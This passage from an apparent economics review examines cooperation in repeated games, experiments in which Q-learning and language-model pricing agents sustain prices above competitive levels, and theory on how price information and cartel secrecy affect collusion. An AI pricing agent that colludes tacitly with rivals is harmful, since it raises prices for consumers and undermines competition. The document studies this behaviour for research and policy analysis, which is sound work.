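which gives p ≥ 1/17, or about 6 percent. With four periods the figure is 20 percent, and with two it is 100 percent. A longer game makes cooperation less risky because the possible gain grows with every period, while a cooperator still loses only once before it starts to defect.

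Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, write the measure for a game of H periods as

riskiness = l / ((H − 1) + l − g)

Here g is the gain from undercutting a cooperator, and l is the loss from cooperating with a defector. Each is divided by the amount a player gains per period when both players cooperate rather than defect. In Harrington's example, g is (6 − 4)/(4 − 2) = 1 and l is (2 − 1)/(4 − 2) = 0.5.

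This formula leaves out plans such as cooperating until the last period and then undercutting, which would always earn more against a cooperator than the purely cooperative plan. It therefore measures how much trust a player needs to start cooperating and doesn't predict when cooperation will end.

In games with a random end, riskiness falls as the chance of continuing rises, and it reaches 50 percent when that chance is (g + l)/(1 + g + l). In Harrington's example that chance is 0.6, and the critical discount factor is 0.5. Between these two values, two firms can sustain the high price in theory, but a firm should try it only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

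*Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, by Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, sorts 161 experimental sessions with random ends by these two thresholds. Cooperation averaged 10.5 percent where theory rules it out, 18.6 percent where it is possible but riskiness is above one half, and 53.6 percent where riskiness is below one half. The higher threshold is clearly the better guide to cooperation, though it leaves a lot unexplained.

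People also need time to respond to the chance that a game will continue. In their survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016, published in 2018), Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data on 2,415 participants from 15 papers. For one typical set of payoffs, they estimated how cooperation in the first period would change if the chance of continuing rose from about 10 to about 90 percent.

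| Game played | Cooperation at a 10.5 percent chance | Cooperation at an 89.5 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 62% |
| Seventh | 30% | 69% |
| Fifteenth | 20% | 81% |

The estimates for the fifteenth game come from fewer experiments, but the effect had already tripled by the seventh game. An experiment in which people play only one game, such as Normann and Wallace's, will probably understate how much the horizon matters.

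### Length, payoffs and experience under a known end

Embrey and colleagues tested whether riskiness also explains cooperation when players know which period is last. Their participants played 20 or 30 games of either four or eight periods, randomly re-paired for each game. Mutual cooperation paid 51 per period and mutual defection 39. Under the difficult payoffs, a player who defected against a cooperator got 87 and the cooperator got 5. Under the easy payoffs, they got 63 and 22. Cooperation is equally risky in four-period games with easy payoffs and eight-period games with difficult ones.

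| Payoffs and length | Riskiness | First period, games 1–15 | First period, games 16–30 | Last period, games 1–15 | Last period, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 periods | 100% | 29% | 20% | 4% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 periods | 41% | 49% | 57% | 8% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 periods | 41% | 49% | 45% | 10% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 periods | 19% | 80% | 88% | 9% | 3% |

(The last four columns show the percentage of players who cooperated.)

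The riskiness of cooperating accounts for most of the pattern. Another popular explanation is that people cooperate in longer games because they can't reason back through so many periods. If that were the main reason, the eight-period game with difficult payoffs should have produced more cooperation than the four-period game with easy ones, but the first-period rates did not differ significantly. In the later games, those rates were 57 percent with eight periods and 45 percent with four, so length may have a small separate effect.

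The experiment also helps to resolve a contradiction in earlier work. Selten and Stoecker found that people defected earlier as they gained experience, while Andreoni and Miller found in 1993 that the first defection came later. Embrey and colleagues reanalyzed the data from Andreoni and Miller's experiment and four others, and concluded that people learn two things. Beginners switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With experience, they learn to cooperate steadily up to some period and defect from then on, which removes many early defections. They also learn to plan that switch for an earlier period.

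In the easy eight-period games, cooperation in the first period rose as people played more games. But among pairs whose cooperation lasted beyond that period, the most common breakdown point moved earlier by about one period every ten games. Average cooperation over all periods combines these two trends, so it can rise or fall depending on how many games people play.

A known end therefore reliably causes undercutting in the last periods, at least once people have some experience. In the five earlier experiments, cooperation in the last period of the last game was 12 percent or lower under nine of the eleven combinations of payoffs and length. One of the two exceptions was in an experiment where people played only two games. A known end can prevent nearly all cooperation in a short game but hardly affect the start of a longer one. In the first period of the last game, cooperation was 13 to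 14 percent in games of two periods, 32 to 34 percent in games of four, and 63 to 93 percent in games of eight or ten.

It's less clear whether cooperation would eventually disappear from long games too. Embrey and colleagues estimated a learning rule for each participant and simulated up to 1,000 further games. Under the easy eight-period conditions, cooperation kept declining, but so slowly that the first-period rate could stay above 80 percent even after long experience. Under the other three conditions, it soon fell below 10 percent. They also describe an experiment by Mao and colleagues, in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-period games over twenty weekdays. Participants undercut earlier as time went on, but partial cooperation had mostly stabilized after the first week. About 40 percent never undercut first, even when this cost them a lot.

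How quickly rivals can react also matters. Friedman and Oprea found far more cooperation when players could change their choice at any moment than when they had eight separate periods. When players can react at any moment, whoever undercuts first profits only until the other responds, so the gain is tiny, as in Radner's theory. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015) even found that people who could react almost instantly cooperated more easily with a known end than with a random one. They still undercut each other near the end, but did so later as they gained experience, whereas the students in Bielefeld did so earlier. Sellers whose software can answer a price cut within seconds may be closer to this case than to a game of ten periods.

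## End dates and patience among AI agents

When people know which period is the last, they tend to undercut each other as it approaches. Whether AI sellers do the same depends on what they know about the future. Studies use "horizon" to mean three different things.

A Q-learning seller's horizon is set by its discount factor, which multiplies the value of the next state every time the seller updates its table, so the factor always applies. A language-model seller is often given its horizon in a prompt, which contains a discount factor and an instruction to maximise discounted profit, but the model may not act on that instruction. An experimenter can also give a language model information about when the market will end, such as which period is the last or the chance that the market will continue.

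### Why a Q-learning seller cannot see the end coming

The standard Q-learning seller picks its price from the row of its Q-table for the previous period's prices. After both sellers charge 1.93, it uses the same row in period 10 as in period 10,000. It cannot plan a price cut for the final period, so backward induction never starts.

Training in short markets would not change this. If two sellers train in thousands of ten-period markets, the row for two high prices averages experience from early periods, when more profit follows, with experience from the last period, when none does. The resulting estimates are much as they would be if the market had a constant chance of ending after every period.

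A programmer could add the period number to the state, which would make the table about ten times as large. In period 10 there would be no future value to add to the current profit, so the seller could learn that undercutting is profitable. The lower values for period 10 would then carry over into the estimates for period 9, and so on back to period 1. The seller could reach the result of backward induction by trial and error, without reasoning about its rival.

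A language model can keep track of an end date without a bigger table. If the prompt gives the market's length as ten periods and the current period as the seventh, the model can work out how many remain. Its training text probably also included explanations of backward induction.

### Q-learning programs and people in the same dilemmas

In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) compared Q-learning programs with people in twelve versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 32, 40 or 48 each, depending on the version, and two defectors earn 25 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 50 and the cooperator earns 12. The programs had a discount factor of 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95. For people, the same number was the chance that the game continued after each round.

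Each program's memory held only the last round, so its table had four rows and two columns. The programs used the main learning and exploration settings from Calvano and colleagues' 2020 experiment. Training usually continued until neither program had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, and cooperation was then averaged over 1,000 more rounds. Each version had 1,000 pairs of programs. The human results combine earlier experiments with new sessions involving 240 participants.

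The table is sorted by how risky it is to cooperate, measured as the lowest probability of meeting a cooperator at which cooperating is worthwhile. The last three columns show the percentage of cooperative choices.

| Discount factor or chance of continuing | Payoff for mutual cooperation | Riskiness | People | Q-learning, standard | Q-learning, 50 times the exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
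| 0.50 | 32 | 100% | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 81% | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 40 | 72% | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 48 | 38% | 45 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 27% | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 32 | 22% | 36 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 48 | 16% | 68 | 31 | 27 |
| 0.95 | 32 | 10% | 52 | 38 | 8 |
| 0.90 | 40 | 9% | 80 | 39 | 20 |
| 0.90 | 48 | 6% | 89 | 66 | 81 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 5% | 83 | 55 | 85 |
| 0.95 | 48 | 3% | 88 | 60 | 91 |

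People cooperated more than the standard programs in all twelve versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. Both generally cooperated more when the future counted for more, but the programs needed much safer conditions. People cooperated almost half the time at a riskiness of 38 percent, while the standard programs cooperated less than 10 percent of the time in every version with a riskiness above 20 percent.

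Kasberger and colleagues suggest that people bring a lifetime of practice in cooperating, whereas a program starts with none. Early in training, a program also faces a rival that mostly acts at random, and defecting always earns more against such a rival.

Extra exploration made the programs respond more sharply to the conditions. Cooperation rose in the three versions with a riskiness of 6 percent or less, and it fell or stayed at zero in all the others. In the two safest versions, the programs ended up cooperating slightly more than people did.

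This may explain why Werner found the opposite, that pairs of Q-learning sellers charged more than pairs of people. Werner's programs were patient too, and their settings were chosen for good results. Patient programs with well-chosen settings can match or beat people, but programs with ordinary settings often do worse.

### Cooperation that does not rest on retaliation

People and programs also cooperated in different ways. In the four versions with a high chance of continuing (0.9 or 0.95) and a payoff of 40 or 48, between 83 and 95 percent of people used some form of tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last choice, or grim trigger. The programs hardly ever learned grim trigger, and many used win-stay, lose-shift, the rule Werner's best two-seller program followed.

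When the payoff was 48 and the discount factor was 0.9 or more, the programs' most common strategy was what Kasberger and colleagues call *win-shift, lose-shift*, which cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round. Two programs that use it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate half the time. In a market, the price would alternate between high and low.

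A program can learn this strategy by accident, much as in the spontaneous coupling that Banchio and Mantegazza described. If both programs happen, at about the same time, to start responding to mutual defection by cooperating, both earn more and keep responding that way.

Two programs using this strategy are never in equilibrium, because either could gain by defecting in the cooperative round. Yet the strategy became more common as the discount factor rose. With a payoff of 48, its share rose from 5 percent of programs at a discount factor of 0.5 to 64 percent at 0.95. Its spread is also why cooperation fell from 66 to 60 percent between 0.9 and 0.95. So when Q-learning sellers charge more because they are more patient, the threat of retaliation is not necessarily what keeps their prices high.

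Kasberger and colleagues also split the training into separate games of random length, which is closer to how people play. Pairs that stayed together behaved much as before. But when ten programs changed partners after every game, cooperation stayed below 10 percent unless the discount factor was 0.95 and the payoff for mutual cooperation was at least 40. Win-shift, lose-shift disappeared, and most of the remaining cooperation came from grim trigger. Changing partners seems to have mattered much more than the random game length.

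### Patience set in the prompt

Keppo and colleagues gave patient language-model sellers a discount factor of 0.95 in the prompt and impatient ones a factor of 0. They ran each condition ten times with their standard DeepSeek model and five times with GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. The percentages show how far the average price was from the competitive price of 1.47.

| Sellers | DeepSeek price | Difference | GPT-5-mini price | Difference |
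|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | +22% | 2.31 | +57% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | +10% | 2.00 | +36% |
| Two impatient | 1.47 | about 0% | 1.05 | −29% |

The DeepSeek prices follow the order that theory predicts, but the prices set by the pair with one patient and one impatient seller are harder to explain. In Keppo and colleagues' model, collusion requires both sellers to be patient enough, so one impatient seller should bring the price down to 1.47. In a typical run, the patient seller instead settled at about 1.65 and the impatient one at about 1.60.

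Price leadership could account for most of this gap. When one seller charges more, some of its buyers go to the other seller, which can then profitably raise its own price. If the impatient seller always charges whatever earns it the most given the patient seller's last price, the market's demand formula puts the patient seller's best constant price at about 1.63 and the impatient seller's response at about 1.54. The average of the two is 8 percent above the competitive price, close to the 10 percent in the experiment. Neither seller has to threaten the other, and both earn more than they would under competition.

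Keppo and colleagues see the same pattern in the GPT-5-mini results, only more extreme, which is right for prices. Making one seller impatient lowered the price, but it probably also brought the pair much closer to full collusion. The two patient sellers' price of 2.31 is far above the joint-monopoly price of 1.92, so it is not simply a sign of better collusion. If both charge 2.31, each earns 0.239, barely more than the 0.223 they would earn under competition, and the collusion index is only 0.14. If both sellers in the mixed pair charge 2.00, each earns 0.333 and the index is 0.96.

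The impatient GPT-5-mini sellers made the opposite mistake. At a price of 1.05, each earned about 0.02 per period. Either could have raised its price to 1.33 and earned about 0.08 in the same period, so maximizing current profit can't explain their low prices. Two patient sellers with an added instruction to avoid collusion ended up at a similar price, 1.04. GPT-5-mini may have treated a discount factor of 0 as a general cue to compete hard instead of using it in a calculation.

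The experiment used only discount factors of 0 and 0.95, which makes it hard to tell these explanations apart. A model that calculates should respond to changes between those values, especially near 0.39, the critical discount factor for two sellers in this market. A model that only picks up a cue might treat 0.3 and 0.6 alike.

### Language models that know the last round

The best evidence on known end dates comes from Affonso (2026), *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which tested 25 models in ten-round prisoner's dilemma games. The prompt included the line "10 rounds total", the payoffs and the full history. Each player received 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 5 and the other player received nothing.

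Some models cooperated much less in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time in the first round and more than 54 percent of the time through the ninth, but never in the tenth and last. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated at first and still did so 57 percent of the time in the last round, far more often than experienced people do. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3 percent of the time in every round.

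Gemini's sudden drop is hard to explain except as a response to the known end. The cause of Claude's gradual decline is less clear. Its opponents included other models and simple programs, some of which always defected, so Claude may have been reacting to defections rather than to the approaching end. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but says the experiment cannot rule out that Claude doesn't apply backward induction.

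Gemini 3 Pro's play seems to reflect only one step of backward reasoning, since it still often cooperated in round 9. Affonso compares this behavior to reputation-building in the theory of Kreps and colleagues, but a model that only took into account that defection in the last round can't be punished would behave the same way.

A known end date would do little to limit collusion between sellers like these. In the ten-period version of Harrington's example, two firms earn 40 each if they charge the high price in every period, and 38 each if they both undercut in the tenth. People learn to undercut earlier after playing many such games, but a model that starts each game with no record of the previous ones can't learn this from experience. Its operator could change that by saving the model's notes between games.

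There are two reasons not to apply these results directly to prices. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated in the dilemma, yet four copies of it charged far more than the joint-monopoly price in Lee's markets. Cooperation also changed sharply from one model generation to the next. The cooperation rate across all rounds fell from 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

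High cooperation in a game of fixed length is not evidence for or against backward induction if the players don't know the length. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects its own first version on this point. The first version compared the models' cooperation rate, 89 to 95 percent through round 15, with the theoretical prediction for a known end, but the prompts had never mentioned an end. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), every game lasts thirty rounds, but the prompt mentions only a good chance of another round.

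### Stated chances of continuing

*Online Appendix for Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports results for the same twelve dilemmas with GPT-3.5, run before the 2026 version of the study. The prompt stated the chance of another round, included a quiz to check comprehension, and repeated the chance of ending before each choice. The cooperation rate was between 75 and 82 percent in every dilemma. It was 76 percent even in the one dilemma where theory rules out cooperation, in which the chance of continuing was one half and mutual cooperation paid 32.

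GPT-3.5 is an old model, and it had to give each choice without any reasoning. A result for newer models is also puzzling. In *CoopEval* (2026), reputation systems, which give players information about one another's past behavior, were more effective when the game was less likely to continue. Theory predicts the reverse, since a reputation is worth less when fewer rounds remain. Some other experiments can't show how models respond to the chance of continuing because they keep it fixed. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), for example, it is always 99 percent.

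Models can also get the arithmetic wrong. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes a Gemini model playing a game with a 75 percent chance of ending after each round. It gave the expected length as four rounds and chose to cooperate because there would be time to benefit. The correct expected length is 1/0.75, or about 1.3 rounds; four would be correct if the game had a 75 percent chance of continuing.

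The mistake affects what Gemini should do. With payoffs of 5 for undercutting, 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, the critical discount factor is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. Two calculating players could therefore sustain cooperation if the chance of another round were 75 percent, as Gemini seems to have had in mind, but not at the actual 25 percent. One explanation isn't enough to tell how common such errors are, but it is a reason for experimenters to check how a model understood the horizon before they interpret its choices.

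### The missing pricing experiment

The main pricing experiments with language models do not give sellers an end date. Fish and colleagues' markets run for 300 periods, but the prompt does not include this number. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) lists the main parts of a prompt with the same design, and an end date is not among them. Keppo and colleagues tell sellers the current period but not the last one, and Lee's prompt describes a game of unknown length. No published pricing experiment seems to have given language-model sellers an end date, so how they would respond to one is unknown.

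A good test could borrow from experiments with people. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), people and algorithms set prices in a market with a 95 percent chance of continuing after each period. The participants knew this chance but not how long each market would last. The researchers had drawn the lengths in advance to keep them the same in every session.

In an experiment with language models, the market should first run long enough for prices to settle, which took about 195 periods for Keppo and colleagues' pairs. The experimenter could tell one group of sellers at the start that period 300 is the last. A second group could hear that the market will run for at least 300 periods, with a 95 percent chance of continuing after period 300 and after each later period. For a third group, that chance could be 10 percent, which is too low to sustain the joint-monopoly price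 from then on. The experimenter would compare the groups only over the first 300 periods, so differences in how long the markets ran wouldn't affect the comparison.

If fear of retaliation keeps prices high, prices should drop near period 300 in the first group but not in the second. If prices stay high because sellers have stopped adjusting them, as Claude and Gemini sellers often seemed to do in Lee's markets, the announced end should make little difference. A drop from the first period would suggest that the model had matched the market to a textbook problem and applied the textbook answer.

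A seller's price in period 300 would show more about what it expects from its rival than a choice between cooperating and defecting can. Suppose two sellers have been charging 1.92. A seller that expects its rival to hold that price once more should cut to 1.66, the most profitable cut. A seller that expects its rival to reason the same way should go lower, towards the competitive price of 1.47. In a prisoner's dilemma, both price cuts would count as defecting.

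The same pairs should then play the whole market again, perhaps twenty times, with some sellers keeping their notes from earlier markets and others starting without any. If the sellers with notes start undercutting earlier in each new market, as Selten and Stoecker's students did, a known end date would become a stronger check on collusion as AI sellers gained experience.

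## Price information in theory and among people

Rivals can't punish a price cut they don't notice, just as they can't punish one made in a known last period. How much they notice depends on their price feedback, which may show each rival's price or only an average or total, may be exact or noisy, and may arrive immediately or late. More accurate feedback mostly helps sellers collude, as economists and competition authorities usually assume better feedback does. But faster feedback can hurt collusion when it is noisy, and information about rivals' profits can make sellers compete harder.

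### Price cuts that rivals may miss

*A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) identifies secret price cuts as the main threat to collusion. The more discounts a seller gives, the more likely a rival is to hear about one. If a rival has a 1 percent chance of hearing about any single discount, it has a 63 percent chance of hearing about at least one of 100 (1 − 0.99^100) and is almost certain to hear about one of 1,000. Stigler therefore expected colluding sellers to keep to the agreed price with small shops but cut it for large chains. He also expected collusion to work especially well against governments that open sealed bids in public, because every bidder then learns what the others offered.

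A seller that can't see a rival's discounts may still notice that it is losing customers. But customers also switch for other reasons, so a price-cutter can win a few without arousing suspicion. Stigler estimated how many, assuming that a seller becomes suspicious only if it loses unusually many customers and one rival gains unusually many of them. In a market with 20 buyers, each with a 95 percent chance of staying with its usual seller, a price-cutter with one rival could raise its sales by 6.9 percent unnoticed. With four rivals, it could gain 11.4 percent from each, or about 46 percent in total. In a market with 400 buyers, the total gain falls to 1.5 percent with one rival and about 8 percent with four. Extra sellers therefore make secret price cuts more tempting, especially when there are few buyers.

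Overgaard and Møllgaard (2005), in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly*, add the chance of detection to the formula for the critical discount factor. Suppose rivals notice a price cut with probability ρ and then return to the competitive price for good. If they miss it, they keep charging the high price. A seller that cuts its price once can expect

π_D + δ × (ρπ_N + (1 − ρ)π_C)/(1 − δ)

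Holding the high price is worth π_C/(1 − δ), which is at least as much when

δ ≥ (π_D − π_C)/((π_D − π_C) + ρ(π_C − π_N))

If rivals notice every price cut, ρ is 1 and this formula reduces to the earlier one. The table applies this formula to the test market with logit demand.

| Chance that rivals notice a cut | Critical discount factor, 2 sellers | Critical discount factor, 5 sellers |
|---|---|---|
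| 100% | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| 25% | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 5% | 0.93 | 0.97 |

Patient sellers can collude with little price information. At a discount factor of 0.95, two sellers can sustain the joint-monopoly price if they notice just 3.4 percent of price cuts, and five sellers need to notice about 8.5 percent. These figures depend on the threat of permanent punishment. If two sellers went back to the high price after one period of competition, they would have to notice 68 percent of cuts.

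Late information has a similar effect. If rivals always learn of a price cut, but s periods late, the price-cutter profits for s + 1 periods, and the critical discount factor becomes the (s + 1)th root of its value without the delay. For two sellers, a delay of one period raises it from 0.39 to 0.63, and a delay of nine periods raises it to 0.91. At a discount factor of 0.95, collusion could survive a delay of up to 17 periods with two sellers and 8 with five.

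A 10 percent chance of detection each period gives a persistent price-cutter ten profitable periods on average. The critical discount factor is then 0.87, compared with 0.91 when detection always comes after ten periods. Uncertain detection deters price-cutting more because the punishment might start right away.

Collusion also depends on what buyers know about prices. Overgaard and Møllgaard point out that a price cut attracts few new customers if buyers can't see it, so sellers have little reason to make one. When buyers can compare prices easily, undercutting is more profitable, but the competition that follows as punishment is also harsher, so the overall effect on collusion can go either way. A website that publishes every price informs rivals as well as buyers, so it could make collusion easier even if it is meant to help buyers.

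### Price wars that nobody started

In the formula above, sellers sometimes miss a price cut, but they never suspect one that didn't happen. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied sellers who can make both mistakes. These sellers choose how much to produce and see only the market price, which falls if someone overproduces or if demand is weak. They settle on a *trigger price*, and whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to competitive output for a fixed number of periods and then resume colluding.

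In equilibrium no seller cheats, but price wars still break out when demand is weak. The sellers know that weak demand caused the low price. They still go through with the price war because overproducing would become profitable if low prices didn't trigger one.

Harrington's example, with a discount factor of 0.95, can show how much firms lose when they cannot see each other's prices. Suppose that weak demand sets off a false alarm in 10 percent of periods even when both firms charge the high price. If a price cut raises the chance of an alarm to 45 percent, the firms need price wars of at least five periods to deter it. Colluding is then worth 68 to each firm, compared with 80 under perfect information and 40 under permanent competition. If a price cut raises the chance of an alarm only to 30 percent, price wars have to last 15 periods and the value of colluding drops to 60, so the firms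 lose half of the gain from collusion even though neither ever cheats.

Sellers can reduce these losses by giving up some profit in normal periods. Overproducing is then less tempting, so they can deter it with fewer or shorter price wars. Green and Porter cite earlier work by Porter showing that the most profitable collusive scheme makes this trade-off.

Green and Porter argue that an industry that alternates between high prices and price wars may be colluding as well as its information allows, even if its attempts to collude seem to keep failing. Authorities therefore shouldn't take price wars as proof that competition works. However, Green and Porter thought sellers would probably need an explicit agreement to settle on a scheme this complicated, so their theory is a better guide to cartels than to tacit collusion.

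### When faster reactions hurt collusion

Fast reactions make collusion easier when sellers see each other's prices exactly, but not necessarily when that information is noisy. In *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991) compared three changes that are equivalent under perfect information but have different effects under imperfect information: a lower interest rate, a shorter period between moves, and a shorter delay before players receive accumulated information.

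When sellers learn about each other only from occasional reports, the effect of faster price changes depends on whether those reports are bad news or good news. If they are bad news, such as a customer mentioning a rival's secret discount, a seller can respond to each one however often it changes its price. If they are good news, which arrives more often when rivals are cooperating, a seller would have to punish its rivals when no report arrives. But when sellers change prices every minute, nearly every period passes without a report, so a missing report is almost no evidence of cheating and cooperation breaks down. Pearce and colleagues found that releasing information later, in larger batches, can help players cooperate.

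*Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, by Sannikov and Skrzypacz, gives a stronger result. Two sellers of identical goods choose how much to produce and see only a market price that fluctuates continuously around a level set by their total output. As the time between moves shrinks towards zero, the highest profit the sellers can sustain falls to the competitive level.

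In their numerical example, the average price is 1 minus total output, production costs nothing, and the interest rate is 10 percent a year. Full collusion would raise profits 12.5 percent above the competitive level. If the sellers can act 100 times a year, no scheme raises profits by more than 1.5 percent, which corresponds to a collusion index of 0.12.

The reason is that a short period contains little evidence. If one seller breaks an agreement to share the monopoly output and produces the amount best for itself, the average price drops from 0.50 to 0.375. The table shows how often this drop would set off an alarm in a single period if the sellers accept false alarms in 1 percent of periods.

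| Moves per year | Standard deviation of the average price in one period | Chance that cheating sets off an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 12 | 0.10 | 13% |
| 100 | 0.30 | 3% |
| 365 | 0.57 | 2% |

Testing more often doesn't make up for this. Over a month of daily tests, a seller that cheats every day would set off at least one alarm about 41 percent of the time, but two honest sellers would set one off 26 percent of the time. A single test of the month's average price, with the same 26 percent rate of false alarms, would catch the cheating seller 71 percent of the time.

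Sellers who choose their output daily could agree to judge each other by monthly average prices, but the agreement would fail because they still see the price every day. After two weeks of high prices, a price war is unlikely that month, so each seller can overproduce with little risk. After two weeks of low prices, each would have to reduce output to prevent a war, and would like the other to make part of the reduction. Since both expect this, they overproduce from the start.

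The cartel for lysine, an animal feed additive, ran into this difficulty. Its members first tried to keep the market price at a target, but the price fell and they couldn't tell who was to blame. They then had a trade association collect each company's sales every month, and companies that had sold too much had to buy lysine from those that had sold too little. This gave members monthly figures for each company instead of a continuously moving market price.

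The impossibility result holds only when noisy information arrives continuously, sellers act very quickly, and the signal they see depends only on total output. It doesn't apply to shops that can read each other's posted prices.

### Totals and individual figures

Competition law is generally more lenient toward exchanging industry totals than individual firms' figures, on the theory that sellers can't punish a price-cutter they can't identify. *Information exchange in cartels* (2020) tests this reasoning in Stigler's model of secret price cuts. It finds that, in some circumstances, collusion is difficult when sellers exchange no information but can be nearly perfect once total sales are public.

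A seller that knows total sales in the market can calculate its own market share. A falling share suggests that a rival is winning customers, whereas falling sales may only reflect weak demand. If there are only two sellers, each can also use the total to calculate the other's exact sales, so the legal distinction between totals and individual figures disappears.

Some cartels have deliberately shared only totals. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) describes how members of a graphite cartel passed around a calculator, each secretly adding its own sales, so that everyone saw only the sum. Cartels for plasterboard, copper tubes and a type of polyethylene sent their figures to an intermediary that returned only totals. These cartels were plainly illegal, so a wish to comply with the law doesn't explain why they hid individual figures.

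Sugaya and Wolitzky explain that information can help a seller cheat as well as help its rivals catch it. In their model, each cartel member has a home market and agrees to stay out of the others' markets. A member would easily notice a rival selling in its home market, so detailed sales figures add little to monitoring. But a seller can use the figures to see when demand in a rival's market is strong, which is the best time to enter it.

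Suppose a seller that invades a rival's market gains 10 if demand there is strong and 2 if it is weak, with both equally likely. The resulting price war costs the invader 6 in every later period. A seller that doesn't know the state of demand expects to gain 6 from invading, so a discount factor of 0.5 is enough to deter it. A seller that knows can wait for strong demand and gain 10, so deterring it takes a discount factor of 0.625.

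This is an exception that depends on how the cartel divides the market. In separate work, Sugaya and Wolitzky found conditions under which full transparency is best for colluding sellers. These conditions cover standard markets with linear demand, whether sellers choose output or set prices for differentiated products. The real cases fit the privacy theory, but Sugaya and Wolitzky call their statistical evidence weak.

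*The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (2026) studies bidding rings, groups of firms that choose in advance which of them will win each contract. It shows that a ring can earn more if the chosen winner picks its bid partly at random and keeps it secret from the others, because a member that wants to steal the contract then doesn't know what bid it has to beat. The paper estimates, using a model fitted to one ring's bids, that this may raise profits by about 56 percent.

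Hiding demand can also help sellers collude. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, study an intermediary that observes demand and decides what to tell competing sellers of identical goods. Undercutting is most tempting when demand is high, so sellers who can see that it is high have to lower their collusive price then. They earn more if the intermediary reports low demand levels exactly but does not distinguish among high levels. Suppose costs are zero and buyers purchase s − p units at price p. A monopolist who knew s would charge 4 when s is 8 and 6 when s is 12. If the two are equally likely and the sellers can't tell them apart, they charge 5 in both cases, which is more than the monopolist would charge when s is 8.

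### Copying the most profitable seller

Sellers can also use information about rivals to imitate them. In 1997, Vega-Redondo showed that when sellers choose how much to produce by copying whoever earned the most, they end up producing so much that the price falls to cost, even if none of them is trying to compete harder.

An example with four sellers shows why. Each has a unit cost of 1, and the market price is 100 minus total output. At the one-shot Nash output of 19.8 each, the price is 20.8 and each seller earns 392. If one seller mistakenly raises its output to 24, the price drops to 16.6 and its profit falls to 374. But the other three now earn only 309, so the seller that made the mistake has the highest profit and looks like the one to copy. Once all four produce 24, the price is 4 and each earns 72.

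All the sellers receive the same price, so the largest producer earns the most whenever price is above cost. Sellers who copy the top earner therefore keep raising output until price equals cost, which happens when each produces 24.75 units. Above that output, the largest producer loses the most, so the others have no reason to copy it.

Imitation also pushes prices down in the test market with logit demand. In any period, each seller's profit is proportional to (p − 1)e^(−4p), where p is its own price, and this is largest at p = 1.25. Among sellers charging 1.25 or more, the cheapest therefore earns the most, whatever the number of sellers. If everyone copied the top earner and occasionally tried a new price, prices would drift towards 1.25, which is below the competitive price of 1.47 for two sellers and 1.31 for five. Two sellers who both charge 1.25 earn 0.122 each, which gives a collusion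 index of −0.88.

To imitate in this way, a seller must know who earned the most. A seller who sees rivals' profits knows this directly, while one who sees only their prices can more easily notice undercutting but can't tell whether it was profitable. Information about profits should therefore encourage competition more than information about choices. The distinction is less clear in a quantity market with equal costs, where a seller who sees each rival's output can work out that the largest producer earned the most.

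### Experiments on what sellers see

Oechssler and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that laboratory experiments have repeatedly found that imitation makes markets where sellers choose quantities very competitive. In their own four-seller markets, the price averaged 8.82 over the first 50 of 1,200 periods, compared with a Nash price of 20.8 and a unit cost of 1. This low price is consistent with imitation, but everyone could see all rivals' outputs and profits, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without information about profits.

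Huck, Normann and Oechssler varied the information sellers received in a 1999 experiment with four sellers. Markets became more competitive when people learned their rivals' outputs and profits, and less competitive when they learned more about demand and costs. People who understand the market can work out a good response and have less need to copy others. In 2000, the same researchers found that showing individual rivals' choices and profits, instead of only totals, increased competition mainly in markets where sellers chose output. Since they revealed choices and profits together, their effects can't be separated.

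Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans (2002) varied what people could see about their rivals in markets where three sellers each chose how much to produce. When people saw only total output, markets tended to stay near the Nash level. Collusion became more common when they also saw each rival's output. When they saw each rival's profit as well, some markets colluded and others moved towards the point where price equals cost. A seller who sees everyone's profits can copy the top earner, but can also notice that all of them would earn more if everyone produced as little as the seller with the lowest output.

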